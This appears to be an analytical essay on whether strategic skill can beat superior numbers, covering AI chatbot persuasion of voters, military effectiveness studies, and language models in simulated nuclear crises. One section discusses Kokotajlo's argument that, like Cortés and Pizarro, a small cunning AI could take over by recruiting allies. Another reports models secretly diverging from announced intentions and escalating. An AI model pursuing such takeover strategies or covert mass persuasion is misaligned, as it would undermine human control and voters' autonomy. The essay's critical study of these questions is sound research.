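People hold opinions about candidates more firmly than about most policies. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* describes an experiment on more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in earlier elections. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland the effect was about ten points, perhaps because voters there were less settled in their views. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one person in ten in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. People may not vote the way they tell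 researchers they will.

All these researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to win their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in an eight-week study of 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

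Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Kalla's study is the best evidence so far that lack of attention limits persuasion more than lack of skill does. But a campaign can raise a subject itself, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for it to come up. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates in the American midterm elections used AI agents to text voters, and that these agents can hold thousands of conversations a day.

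Suppose a campaign texts 10 million voters, 2% of them agree to talk, and one in ten of those switches sides. The campaign gains 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the voters it texted. A perfect persuader who converted everyone it spoke to would gain 200,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election but still only 2% of the voters texted. Doubling the number who agree to talk would gain as many votes as doubling the share of them who switch.

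An effect of 0.2% would also be very hard to detect, since a simple experiment would need about 500,000 voters in each group to detect it at two standard errors. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside experiments, we should be able to see it by now, and that we can't. This is evidence against enormous effects, but not against small ones that could still matter in a close race.

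Voters may also distrust AI that tries to persuade them. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, a warning that ChatGPT might be biased made it 28% less persuasive. If opponents publicised a campaign's use of AI, its messages would lose some of their effect but keep most of it.

Opponents can argue back as well as issue warnings. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each person heard from only one persuader. If the effects of opposing arguments cancel, someone who hears the AI on one side and an elite debater on the other would move 4.6 points instead of 12.9, and someone who hears the same AI on both sides would not move at all. A rival could also expose false claims, which would make accuracy matter more than it did in the experiments.

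Rivals can easily buy the same persuasive AI. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $10 million could therefore persuade 133,000 to 208,000 people instead of 100,000, but it would lose this advantage once the other side did the same. After that, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, power might pass to the companies that build the models and can decide which positions they may be used to promote. Such a company's advantage would come from owning the model, and it might have no strategic skill.

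Allies are probably harder to win than voters. A party leader invited to join a coalition has a lot to lose, advisers to consult, and years of experience with the people making the offer. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. They also didn't test negotiators or politicians, the most relevant opponents for a strategist.

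### Telling a ceiling from headroom

Researchers could look for a ceiling on persuasion by repeating the slowed-down AI test with each new generation of models, keeping the length and speed of the messages the same. If much more capable models still only tied with the debaters, people would probably be near the limit of what a short message can achieve. If the new models beat the debaters, there would be room to improve by choosing better what to say, as well as by saying more.

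A test of whether people can be persuaded to act against their self-interest would need higher stakes than £1. Researchers can't ethically trick people out of their savings, but they could give each person £100 to keep or spend on something worth much less, and have either an AI or an experienced salesperson argue for spending it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be supported if the AI and the salespeople did equally well, and refuted if the AI did much better.

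For politics, the most informative experiment would be a real election in which both sides used an AI and one AI was much more capable than the other. It would have to count everyone the campaigns tried to reach, including people who never replied. If the more capable AI won hardly any more votes, there would be a low limit on what any strategist who depends on voters could achieve, even if paid participants in persuasion studies still changed their minds.

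## How far skill offsets numbers and equipment in war

War might give a brilliant planner more scope than an election does, because a country can't ignore an invasion the way voters can ignore a campaign. The classic reason to doubt this comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In *On War* (1832), he compared war to a game of cards and used the word "friction" for the many small accidents that make simple tasks difficult. For example, rain delays a column or a messenger gets lost, and the plan no longer fits events.

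Friction does most harm to elaborate plans. Suppose a general wants four columns to reach a battlefield on the same morning, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving on time. The chance that all four do is only 41%. A much better staff that raised each column's chance to 90% would raise that figure to 66%, but the ordinary staff could get 64% by sending two larger columns instead. Clausewitz still thought skill was useful, since a good general knew from experience how much friction to expect and allowed for it.

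### Measuring skill by what numbers don't explain

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, tried to put a figure on skill. He first calculated how strong one army should have been compared with the other, given their numbers, weapons and positions. He then estimated how strong it had actually been, judging by ground held, casualties and whether it achieved its aim. An army's relative combat effectiveness is

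(actual strength ratio)/(expected strength ratio)

At Antietam, in the American Civil War, Robert E. Lee had 39,000 men against George McClellan's 89,000. Lee had the advantage of defending, but Dupuy expected Lee's army to be only 0.71 times as strong as McClellan's. He judged from the result that it had been 1.16 times as strong, which gives Lee's army a relative effectiveness of 1.16/0.71, or 1.63.

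| Forces compared | Relative effectiveness | Ratio of casualties inflicted per man |
|---|---|---|
| Germans against the Western Allies, 1943–45 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A German tank corps against Soviet forces at Kursk, 1943 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| British against Argentines in the Falklands, 1982 | 2.5–4.0 (a rough estimate) | – |

Dupuy's rule of thumb is that the casualty ratio is about the square of the effectiveness. An army must therefore inflict casualties at about four times the enemy's rate per man to hold its own against an enemy twice as numerous, and at about nine times the rate against one three times as numerous. If this is right, an army needs a large advantage in skill to make up for smaller numbers. The Germans lost at Kursk despite an effectiveness of 2.4, because the Soviets could bring in a fresh army group and the Germans had no comparable reserves.

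These estimates have the same weakness as total factor productivity, because they count everything Dupuy didn't measure as skill. Surprise, bad weather or a wrong score for a tank would change the result. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, describes a simulated battle that matched history only after analysts entered a higher effectiveness for one side. Because that figure was chosen to make the model fit the battle, it can't be evidence that skill decided it.

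Dupuy's claims about the Germans caused a long quarrel in the American army. Lawrence (2020), in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army*, quotes his claim that German soldiers, whether attacking or defending, winning or losing, inflicted casualties at a rate about 50% higher than British and American troops did. One reader recalls a critic's argument that the Germans only seemed better because they were usually defending. Lawrence, who worked for Dupuy, replies that they also had the advantage when they attacked. Another reader suspects that people who praise the German army are thinking of its best tank divisions and forgetting its weak garrison units. Lawrence admits that it is hard to tell from such figures whether one side was improving or the other was getting worse.

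Counting casualties per man can also make the smaller army look more skilled than it is. Suppose 10,000 men meet 5,000 on a road so narrow that only 1,000 from each side can fight at once, and each side loses 500. The smaller army has inflicted twice as many casualties per man, although its soldiers fought no better. A reader's summary of Dupuy's western battles shows a similar pattern: about 1.8 million Allied troops fought 0.9 million Germans, and casualties were nearly equal. Dupuy allowed for differences in position, and says the German advantage persisted when the Germans had more men locally, so limited space to fight can't explain all of it. But even if the estimate of 1.2 is correct, it would offset only 20% more troops, and the Allies had about 90% more.

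### The modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that results depend less on how many troops and weapons an army has than on how it uses them. By 1914, guns had made it suicidal to advance across open ground in large groups. By 1918, some armies had solved this problem with what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Commanders hold reserves and defend in depth, so that a breakthrough at one point doesn't lose the battle.

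Biddle tested his theory on three battles, on statistics and on computer simulations. According to a Washington Examiner review, the battles seemed to favour rival theories based on numbers or technology, but his theory did better in every test. One of the battles was Operation Michael in 1918, when the Germans broke through the British trenches after years of stalemate, though they still lost the war that year.

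The modern system is good evidence that armies could have fought better in 1914. Europe's general staffs had planned for decades and had every reason to get it right, yet they took most of the war to work out how to attack under modern fire, and millions died in the meantime. An army that had understood this in 1914 would have had an enormous advantage.

The later evidence fits a shallower game. Biddle finds that as weapons have become deadlier, the gap between armies that have mastered the system and those that haven't has widened, but results between armies that both use it have changed surprisingly little. This looks like one very large step on the skill chain with small ones above it. However, a historian comparing the armies of 1913 would also have found them evenly matched, and could have concluded that they were near the limit of skill just before they discovered something much better.

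The theory also has to predict results, because skill that analysts can recognise only after a battle is of little help to someone deciding whether to start a war. Biddle recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, even the closest published forecast of American losses was more than twice the true figure, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. Forecasters had counted Iraq's tanks but misjudged how badly its army would use them. Yet The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that, by Biddle's own account, predictions based on how armies use their forces have also been poor.

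### Where military skill comes from

Biddle's theory is hard to test on large numbers of battles because the standard data sets don't record tactics. Biddle and Long instead looked at the societies that armies come from in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. They were responding to researchers such as Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who argue that democracies win more often, partly because they choose their wars more carefully and partly because their soldiers show more initiative and leadership.

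Biddle and Long compared how many enemies each side put out of action for every loss of its own. They found that education and skills, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and Western culture explained most of democracies' apparent advantage. After they allowed for these factors, the effect of democracy was negative. This doesn't refute Reiter and Stam if democracy produces educated soldiers and a trusted army, which Biddle and Long leave an open question.

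Their measure of relations between soldiers and politicians is weak. Like Grauer and Horowitz in a 2012 study, they treated recent coups as a sign of bad relations. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that a country may have had no coups because its army is loyal, or because its ruler fears the army so much that he has made it unable to coordinate.

If Biddle and Long are right, much of military skill is spread across thousands of sergeants and junior officers and takes years to build. A superior planner who took command of a badly trained army could choose better places to attack, but couldn't give its platoons the habit of acting without orders. The planner would gain more by also advising every platoon directly, or if machines did the fighting.

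Numbers seem to matter more in wars than in single battles. In two collections of battles, the Dupuy Institute found that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won, partly because a commander with fewer men usually attacks only when he has some other advantage, such as surprise. For whole wars between states, Henderson and Bayer's *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* found that relative military capabilities had the strongest effect on victory, followed by wealth and then democracy. Biddle, however, says the standard measures of these capabilities predict military results no better than a coin toss. Still, a long war gives the larger side time to replace its losses and copy its opponent's methods, as the Allies could after 1941.

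### Rating generals

Dupuy also scored individual commanders. He assumed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, attributed any unexplained difference at Antietam to the generals, and gave Lee 10 and McClellan 6. He gave Lee only 8 at Gettysburg, which Lee lost, so the scores partly reflect who won. The winner at Antietam is itself disputed, since Dupuy counts the battle as a victory for Lee while others count it as one for the North.

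Most generals fight too few battles for better statistics to help much in measuring their skill. If 1,000 equally able generals each fought five even battles, about 31 would win all five by luck. Generals also face opponents of different ability, so one who beats three incompetent enemies may be no better than one who loses narrowly to Napoleon.

### Three small conquests of large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) supports the view that war is a deep game. It argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. Kokotajlo worries that an AI system might do the same.

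| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European troops | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | Tens of thousands of warriors | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox during the war | Already under way | None |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns new to the Aztecs | Much the same, new to the Incas | Better ships, but enemies sometimes had more cannons |
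| Earlier experience | Spain's conquest of the Canary Islands | Cortés's example | A century of Portuguese forts around Africa |

Cortés defeated the Aztecs with an army made up mostly of local allies. In the final assault on their capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of his side, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in number. By Dupuy's rule of thumb, an army outnumbered 100 to 1 would need to inflict casualties at 10,000 times the enemy's rate per man, but with so many allies, Cortés didn't need to do that. His great achievement was to persuade people who already resented Aztec rule to fight alongside him, and then to keep most of the gains from their victory.

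Recruiting allies is a strategic skill, but it needs suitable conditions. The Aztecs' neighbours had their own reasons to rebel, and without their help Cortés would probably have died in Mexico. His Tlaxcalan allies might reasonably have thought they were using him.

Disease is the main rival explanation. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, but it weakened the Aztecs and the Spaniards' local allies far more, because most Spaniards had caught it as children and were immune. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. When Matthew Barnett and others raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion hasn't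 changed.

Afonso is his best answer, because neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese, and they fought opponents who had gunpowder. But Afonso wanted only to seize and hold ports that his ships could reach, a much smaller task than ruling Mexico. Even that plan partly failed, since he attacked Aden in 1513 but did not gain control of the entrance to the Red Sea.

Cortés's weapons clearly mattered, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough to conquer Mexico. He thinks 500 local warriors would have failed if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He is probably right, but those warriors would also have lacked immunity to smallpox and the reputation of coming from a powerful unknown country. The thought experiment removes several advantages at once, so it can't show that the warriors would have failed for lack of cunning.

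A better comparison is between Cortés and other Spaniards. During the campaign, a second Spanish force landed to arrest him. It was twice the size of his and had similar weapons, but he surprised and defeated it, then recruited the survivors. In 1528 the commander of that force, Pánfilo de Narváez, landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. The difference suggests that commanders mattered, but Narváez also found no rich empire in Florida whose discontented subjects he could recruit.

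His disaster weakens Kokotajlo's reply to the charge that he chose only successes. Kokotajlo says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that the conquistadors didn't fail many times before they succeeded. He also predicted a third case before he found Afonso. Three such conquests from Iberia within a generation are unlikely to be pure luck. But to estimate the chance that a small, skilled force will succeed, we would need a list of every expedition that set out, including those that starved or turned back.

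Experience may have mattered more than intelligence. Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of taking the emperor hostage, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The Incas learned quickly. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards held the capital. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. That advantage would be large against opponents facing a trick for the first time, but smaller against those who already knew about it.

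### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can now watch the same players play through many crises, which historians of generals can't do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

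| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Total against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Payne sees a clear hierarchy in these results, but a player with no advantage would win at least eight of 12 even games about 19% of the time. The head-to-head results also don't give a simple ranking of the three models. Claude beat Gemini 5–1, but GPT-5.2 drew 3–3 with both. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the scenarios' other differences.

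The models reasoned about each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. In games without a deadline, its predictions of opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But in one game, when Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn, it mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

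The games also included friction, by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of turning into something more drastic. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At a 10% chance per action, twenty such actions would produce at least one accident 88% of the time. In Payne's tournament, accidents happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a more limited nuclear attack in the other.

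The rules reward aggression, which makes it hard to judge how well the models played. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and the first side to gain enough territory wins. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, even though it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents in those games. Payne takes this as a challenge to the theory that material power decides conflicts. But under these rules, a player that refuses to escalate will lose territory whatever its arsenal, so the result may reflect the scoring more than how war works.

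No people took part, so the tournament can't show how the models compare with good human strategists. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. In a 2025 tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models stayed so cooperative that they did terribly among hostile opponents. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

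The nuclear game also leaves out most of what a war leader has to manage, such as allies, supplies, public opinion and generals who may disobey. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement can benefit both. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Under Payne's rules, neither leader would have received any credit for that deal.

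## How the depth of real-world competition could be measured

Payne's 21 simulated crises were too few to show which of three language models was the best strategist, and most real leaders face fewer comparable contests than that. The number needed depends on how large an advantage we want to detect. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for telling a true rate p₁ from a reference rate p₀. With the usual settings, it is

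N = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a player who wins 55% of contests from one who wins half, we need

N = ((1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.497)/0.05)² ≈ 780

Someone who made ten large, comparable decisions a year would need 78 years to make enough of them for the test. The number of contests needed falls quickly as the advantage grows, to 194 for a player who wins 60% of the time and 29 for one who wins 75% of the time. A few dozen contests could therefore reveal a planner who was far better than its rivals, but not one who was slightly better. Ten contests are hardly enough to reveal either, because a player would have to win at least nine of them to pass the test, and only someone who wins about 92% of the time has an 80% chance of doing that.

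Researchers could use at least five methods to collect more evidence than one career provides, though some would be much more informative than others about play beyond the human level.

### Agents of graded strength

One approach is to give the same task to increasingly strong players and see whether their results keep improving. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis* (2019) describes how to make such players from a single program. In a card game, its weak, moderate and strong players explored 100, 2,500 and 5,000 simulated continuations.

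Cauwet and colleagues made a similar measurement in Chinese Dark Chess, a game with hidden pieces. On the ordinary board, raising the number of simulations from 300 to 1,000 added 138 Elo points, while raising it from 5,000 to 25,000 added only 36. On a board twice the size, the same increases added 102 and 70 points, so the benefit of extra computing fell more slowly.

A flat curve can mean that players have not yet begun to improve, rather than that they have reached the skill ceiling. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that programs for the board game Hex start at the level of random play, gain about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, and level off at perfect play. Each step up in board size quadruples the computing needed before a program improves at all, so a board nine cells wide needs about 4,000 times as much as one three cells wide. If business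 is like a very large board, a series of weak agents might all do equally badly, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the agents had reached the skill ceiling.

Testing a stronger player helps to rule this out. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 language models each run a simulated trading company that started with $80,000. The models' average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, but a strategy designed by experts reached $436,195 using only information the models could see, so the best model was well below the ceiling. However, Pan and colleagues had also built the market, so the result doesn't show what an experienced merchant would earn in it.

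Researchers also have to choose the players carefully. Cauwet and colleagues describe Go players who each mark a number on the board and resign to anyone with a lower number. These players form an enormously long skill chain, though all of them are terrible at Go. Ratings can also mislead at the top of the chain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess programs may keep improving long after they can beat any human. A study of business or politics should therefore measure money or votes as well as how often one agent beats another.

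### Handicap trials

Suppose an AI system and an experienced manager run rival shops, each with £50,000, and the AI usually earns more. Researchers could raise the manager's capital after each loss and lower it after each win, until the two do equally well. If that happens at £100,000, the AI's extra skill is worth a doubling of capital. This would help show whether a clever newcomer could overcome richer rivals, which a win rate measured with equal capital doesn't show.

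The result is meaningful only if the weaker side can use what it receives. In Pan and colleagues' market, Qwen 3.7 Max used only 22% of its starting capital. Doubling that capital might have changed little, which would have made a stronger rival seem able to overcome almost any amount of extra money. Extra information, such as an early look at the rival's prices, might be a better handicap for such a player. The stronger side also needs practice with the handicap, or it may do as badly as Stockfish did without its queen.

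Chen and colleagues instead varied the competition in a simulated software market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally ran its software company better when the competitor was weaker, and much better when there was no competitor.

To measure headroom, researchers would have to give the handicap to some of the best humans. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had two senior finance professionals manage the same simulated company as the models. The professionals scored $152.2 million and the best model $78.8 million, so in that test the model would have needed the handicap. Two people are also too few to represent the best humans.

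### Random assignment of decision-makers

A manager's record exaggerates their skill if the company gives its best managers the easiest jobs. *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by randomly assigning each manager to four teams in turn. The experiment involved 555 people in 728 teams of three. Each team solved number, shape and word problems, and the manager decided who worked on which kind. Only the team's lowest score of the three counted, so the manager had to notice where the team was falling behind.

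Weidmann and colleagues used individual tests to predict each team's score, then checked whether some managers' teams repeatedly did better than predicted. A manager one standard deviation above average raised a team's score by 0.23 standard deviations. Shuffling people between teams produced an effect this large only about 4% of the time.

This method can show that managers differ in skill without showing which ones are good. If everything else moves a team's score by about one standard deviation, skill explains only 17% of the variation in managers' four-team averages. Each manager would have to lead about 19 teams for skill to explain half. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) compares this kind of experiment with a test in which AI agents act as the followers. Using AI agents could make many more trials affordable.

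In a later version of their study, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) report that a one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality raises a retail store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year. They base this on how well tests of managers' skills predict sales. The true effect may be smaller if the chain sends its better managers to better stores.

Random assignment measures only the spread among the people who take part. In the laboratory, teams whose managers had most wanted the job did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, so a company that promotes its keenest volunteers may never give the job to its best managers. To learn about headroom, researchers would have to include an AI system in the draw. If the AI system made no difference, the job might carry too little power, as it may for American mayors.

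### Many copies in parallel ventures

A person has only one career, but researchers can have a hundred copies of an AI system each run a similar shop. The differences between their results show how much luck matters, and the average result shows how well the system plays.

One run isn't enough to judge a model. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times, it finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. They compared models mainly by the best of three runs, which favours erratic models because, if results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online shop, instead averages all five runs of each model, including bankruptcies.

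Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times, and rankings based on separate sets of five runs largely agreed. But all ten runs used the same market conditions, so the agreement doesn't show that the same models would do best in a different market.

In real businesses, researchers could reduce the effect of shared luck by pairing an AI-run shop with a human-run one in the same town, so that a local slump would hurt both. If the AI earned more in 60% of pairs, 194 pairs would be enough to detect its advantage in a year, while a single pair would need 194 years. Pairing wouldn't help with a mistake that every copy of the AI makes, such as ordering the same unfashionable coat.

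Pan and colleagues can also save the exact state of their market along with the model's notes and files, then let several models continue from there.

### Past decisions and the information of the time

Researchers could also look for better choices that leaders missed. They would pick a set of past decisions without considering how each turned out, gather what the decision-makers could have known, and see whether better analysis would have led to a different choice.

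Hindsight makes it hard to judge past decisions fairly, even for an ordinary language model. As *DatedGPT* (2026) points out, a model that correctly predicts the 2008 stock market crash may have seen it in its training data. The project trained a separate small model for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text available before that year's cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that could, in principle, assess the decisions of July 1914 without any data on the world war they led to. But later information is difficult to keep out. For example, another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

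He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, say that models trained only on text from before a given date give a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts could have been. If a small model of this kind finds a better choice than the one a leader made, the leader could have found it too. If the model doesn't find one, a more capable analyst still might have.

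Scoring the alternatives is harder, because the record shows only what followed from the choice somebody made. The method works best for small investments, since prices show what every other share would have earned and the investor's trades were too small to affect those prices. For a war, researchers would have to guess how the alternatives would have turned out. Archives also leave out much of what ministers heard in private, so a sensible decision can look foolish.

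### Measuring skill and luck from the rules

Silver (2025), in *Quantifying Skill and Chance*, tries to measure skill and luck from a game's rules alone, without any record of results. Skill leverage, K, is the win rate of the best possible player against a random opponent, minus that of a random player against the same opponent. Luck leverage, L, is how much a random player's win rate would change if every chance event went from the worst outcome to the best. Silver combines them in an index that runs from −1 for pure luck to +1 for pure skill:

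S = (K − L)/(K + L)

In Silver's example, a coin flip determines whether a player wins at once or has to choose between a winning option and a losing one. The best player always wins, and a player who chooses at random wins 75% of the time, so K is 0.25. The random player always wins after a lucky flip and wins half the time after an unlucky one, so L is 0.5 and the index S is −0.33. Silver estimates the index at 0 for backgammon and 0.33 for poker.

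Chess and noughts and crosses both score +1, because L is zero in any game without chance. The index therefore can't distinguish a deep game from a shallow one. K doesn't distinguish them either, since Silver gives both games a K of 1. That value also conflicts with the definition of K, which can't be more than 0.5 if two random players each win half the time.

Outside formal games, the calculation needs a complete list of options, chance events and results, which nobody has. Suppose a firm facing a fixed rival can hold its price and win 60% of the time, or cut its price and win 40%. A random choice wins 50% of the time, so K is 0.10. Adding the option of closing every shop, which always loses, lowers the random choice's win rate to 33% and raises K to 0.27. The firm's best choice hasn't changed, but its business now seems to require more skill. Silver also assumes two players, only approximates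 hidden information, and leaves financial markets and other real decisions to future work.

Working from results avoids the need for a list, but according to *Ludometrics* (2018), results alone can't separate the luck inherent in a game from the luck that shows up in a particular group of players. Researchers also need to know something about the players, such as how much they have trained.

### Simulated markets and rivals that learn

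Simulators make most of these experiments much cheaper, but they measure the depth of the simulated world, which may differ from the real world's. In Pan and colleagues' market, public signals reveal the hidden ranking of opportunities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.972. Real merchants seldom have such good evidence, so careful analysis may help much more in the simulation than in a real market.

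Pan and colleagues checked that their market rewards sensible behaviour. Choosing products based on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude alternatives. This is a useful check against shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the same behaviour would have a similar advantage in a real market.

A simulator can also be shallower than the real world, because an agent can't invent a product or sue a rival if the designers left those options out. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a player could finish their simulation with up to $2.2 billion, about 140 times what their simple rule earned. The gap is large, but it comes from the equations they wrote for 26 groups of customers.

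Simulated rivals are often too easy to exploit. In *E-Commerce Bench*, fixed rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), language models run all six firms in a coffee supply chain, so the five firms that aren't being tested can negotiate and respond. But the same model runs those five firms in every test, whereas real competitors would study a strategy after losing to it.

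An advantage of ten percentage points in the chance of winning brings two extra wins, on average, over 20 contests. If rivals learn enough to halve that advantage after each contest, it brings only 0.2. Researchers should therefore let the losers study the records and play again. An agent with one good trick would soon lose its advantage, so an agent that kept finding new tricks after its rivals had countered the old ones would be much better evidence that the game is deep.

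### Which designs could reveal headroom

The table ranks the designs by how well they could separate headroom above the best humans from the spread among humans.

| Rank | Design | Result that would show headroom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graded agents | Results keep rising well past the best humans | Needs several agents better than any human |
| 2 | Handicap trials | Top humans need a large advantage to draw level | Needs at least one such agent |
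| 3 | Past decisions | Analysis finds better choices that leading experts missed | Nobody can observe the alternatives |
| 4 | Parallel copies | The average copy beats the best human managers | Human managers have only one career each |
| 5 | Random assignment | None, unless an AI system joins the draw | Compares people only with one another |

Testing graded agents ranks first because it could show whether still more skill would improve results, whereas a handicap trial measures only the gap between two players. Studying past decisions ranks above running parallel copies because it could reveal missed opportunities even before any AI outperforms people. Parallel copies are most useful when combined with the other designs, since they supply the hundreds of results that the sample-size calculation requires.

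Graded agents can't yet show much about headroom in business, because most models still run simulated companies worse than simple rules do. Persuasion is a better place to start, since AI already changes opinions more than champion debaters do. Researchers could study business once some models outperform good managers.
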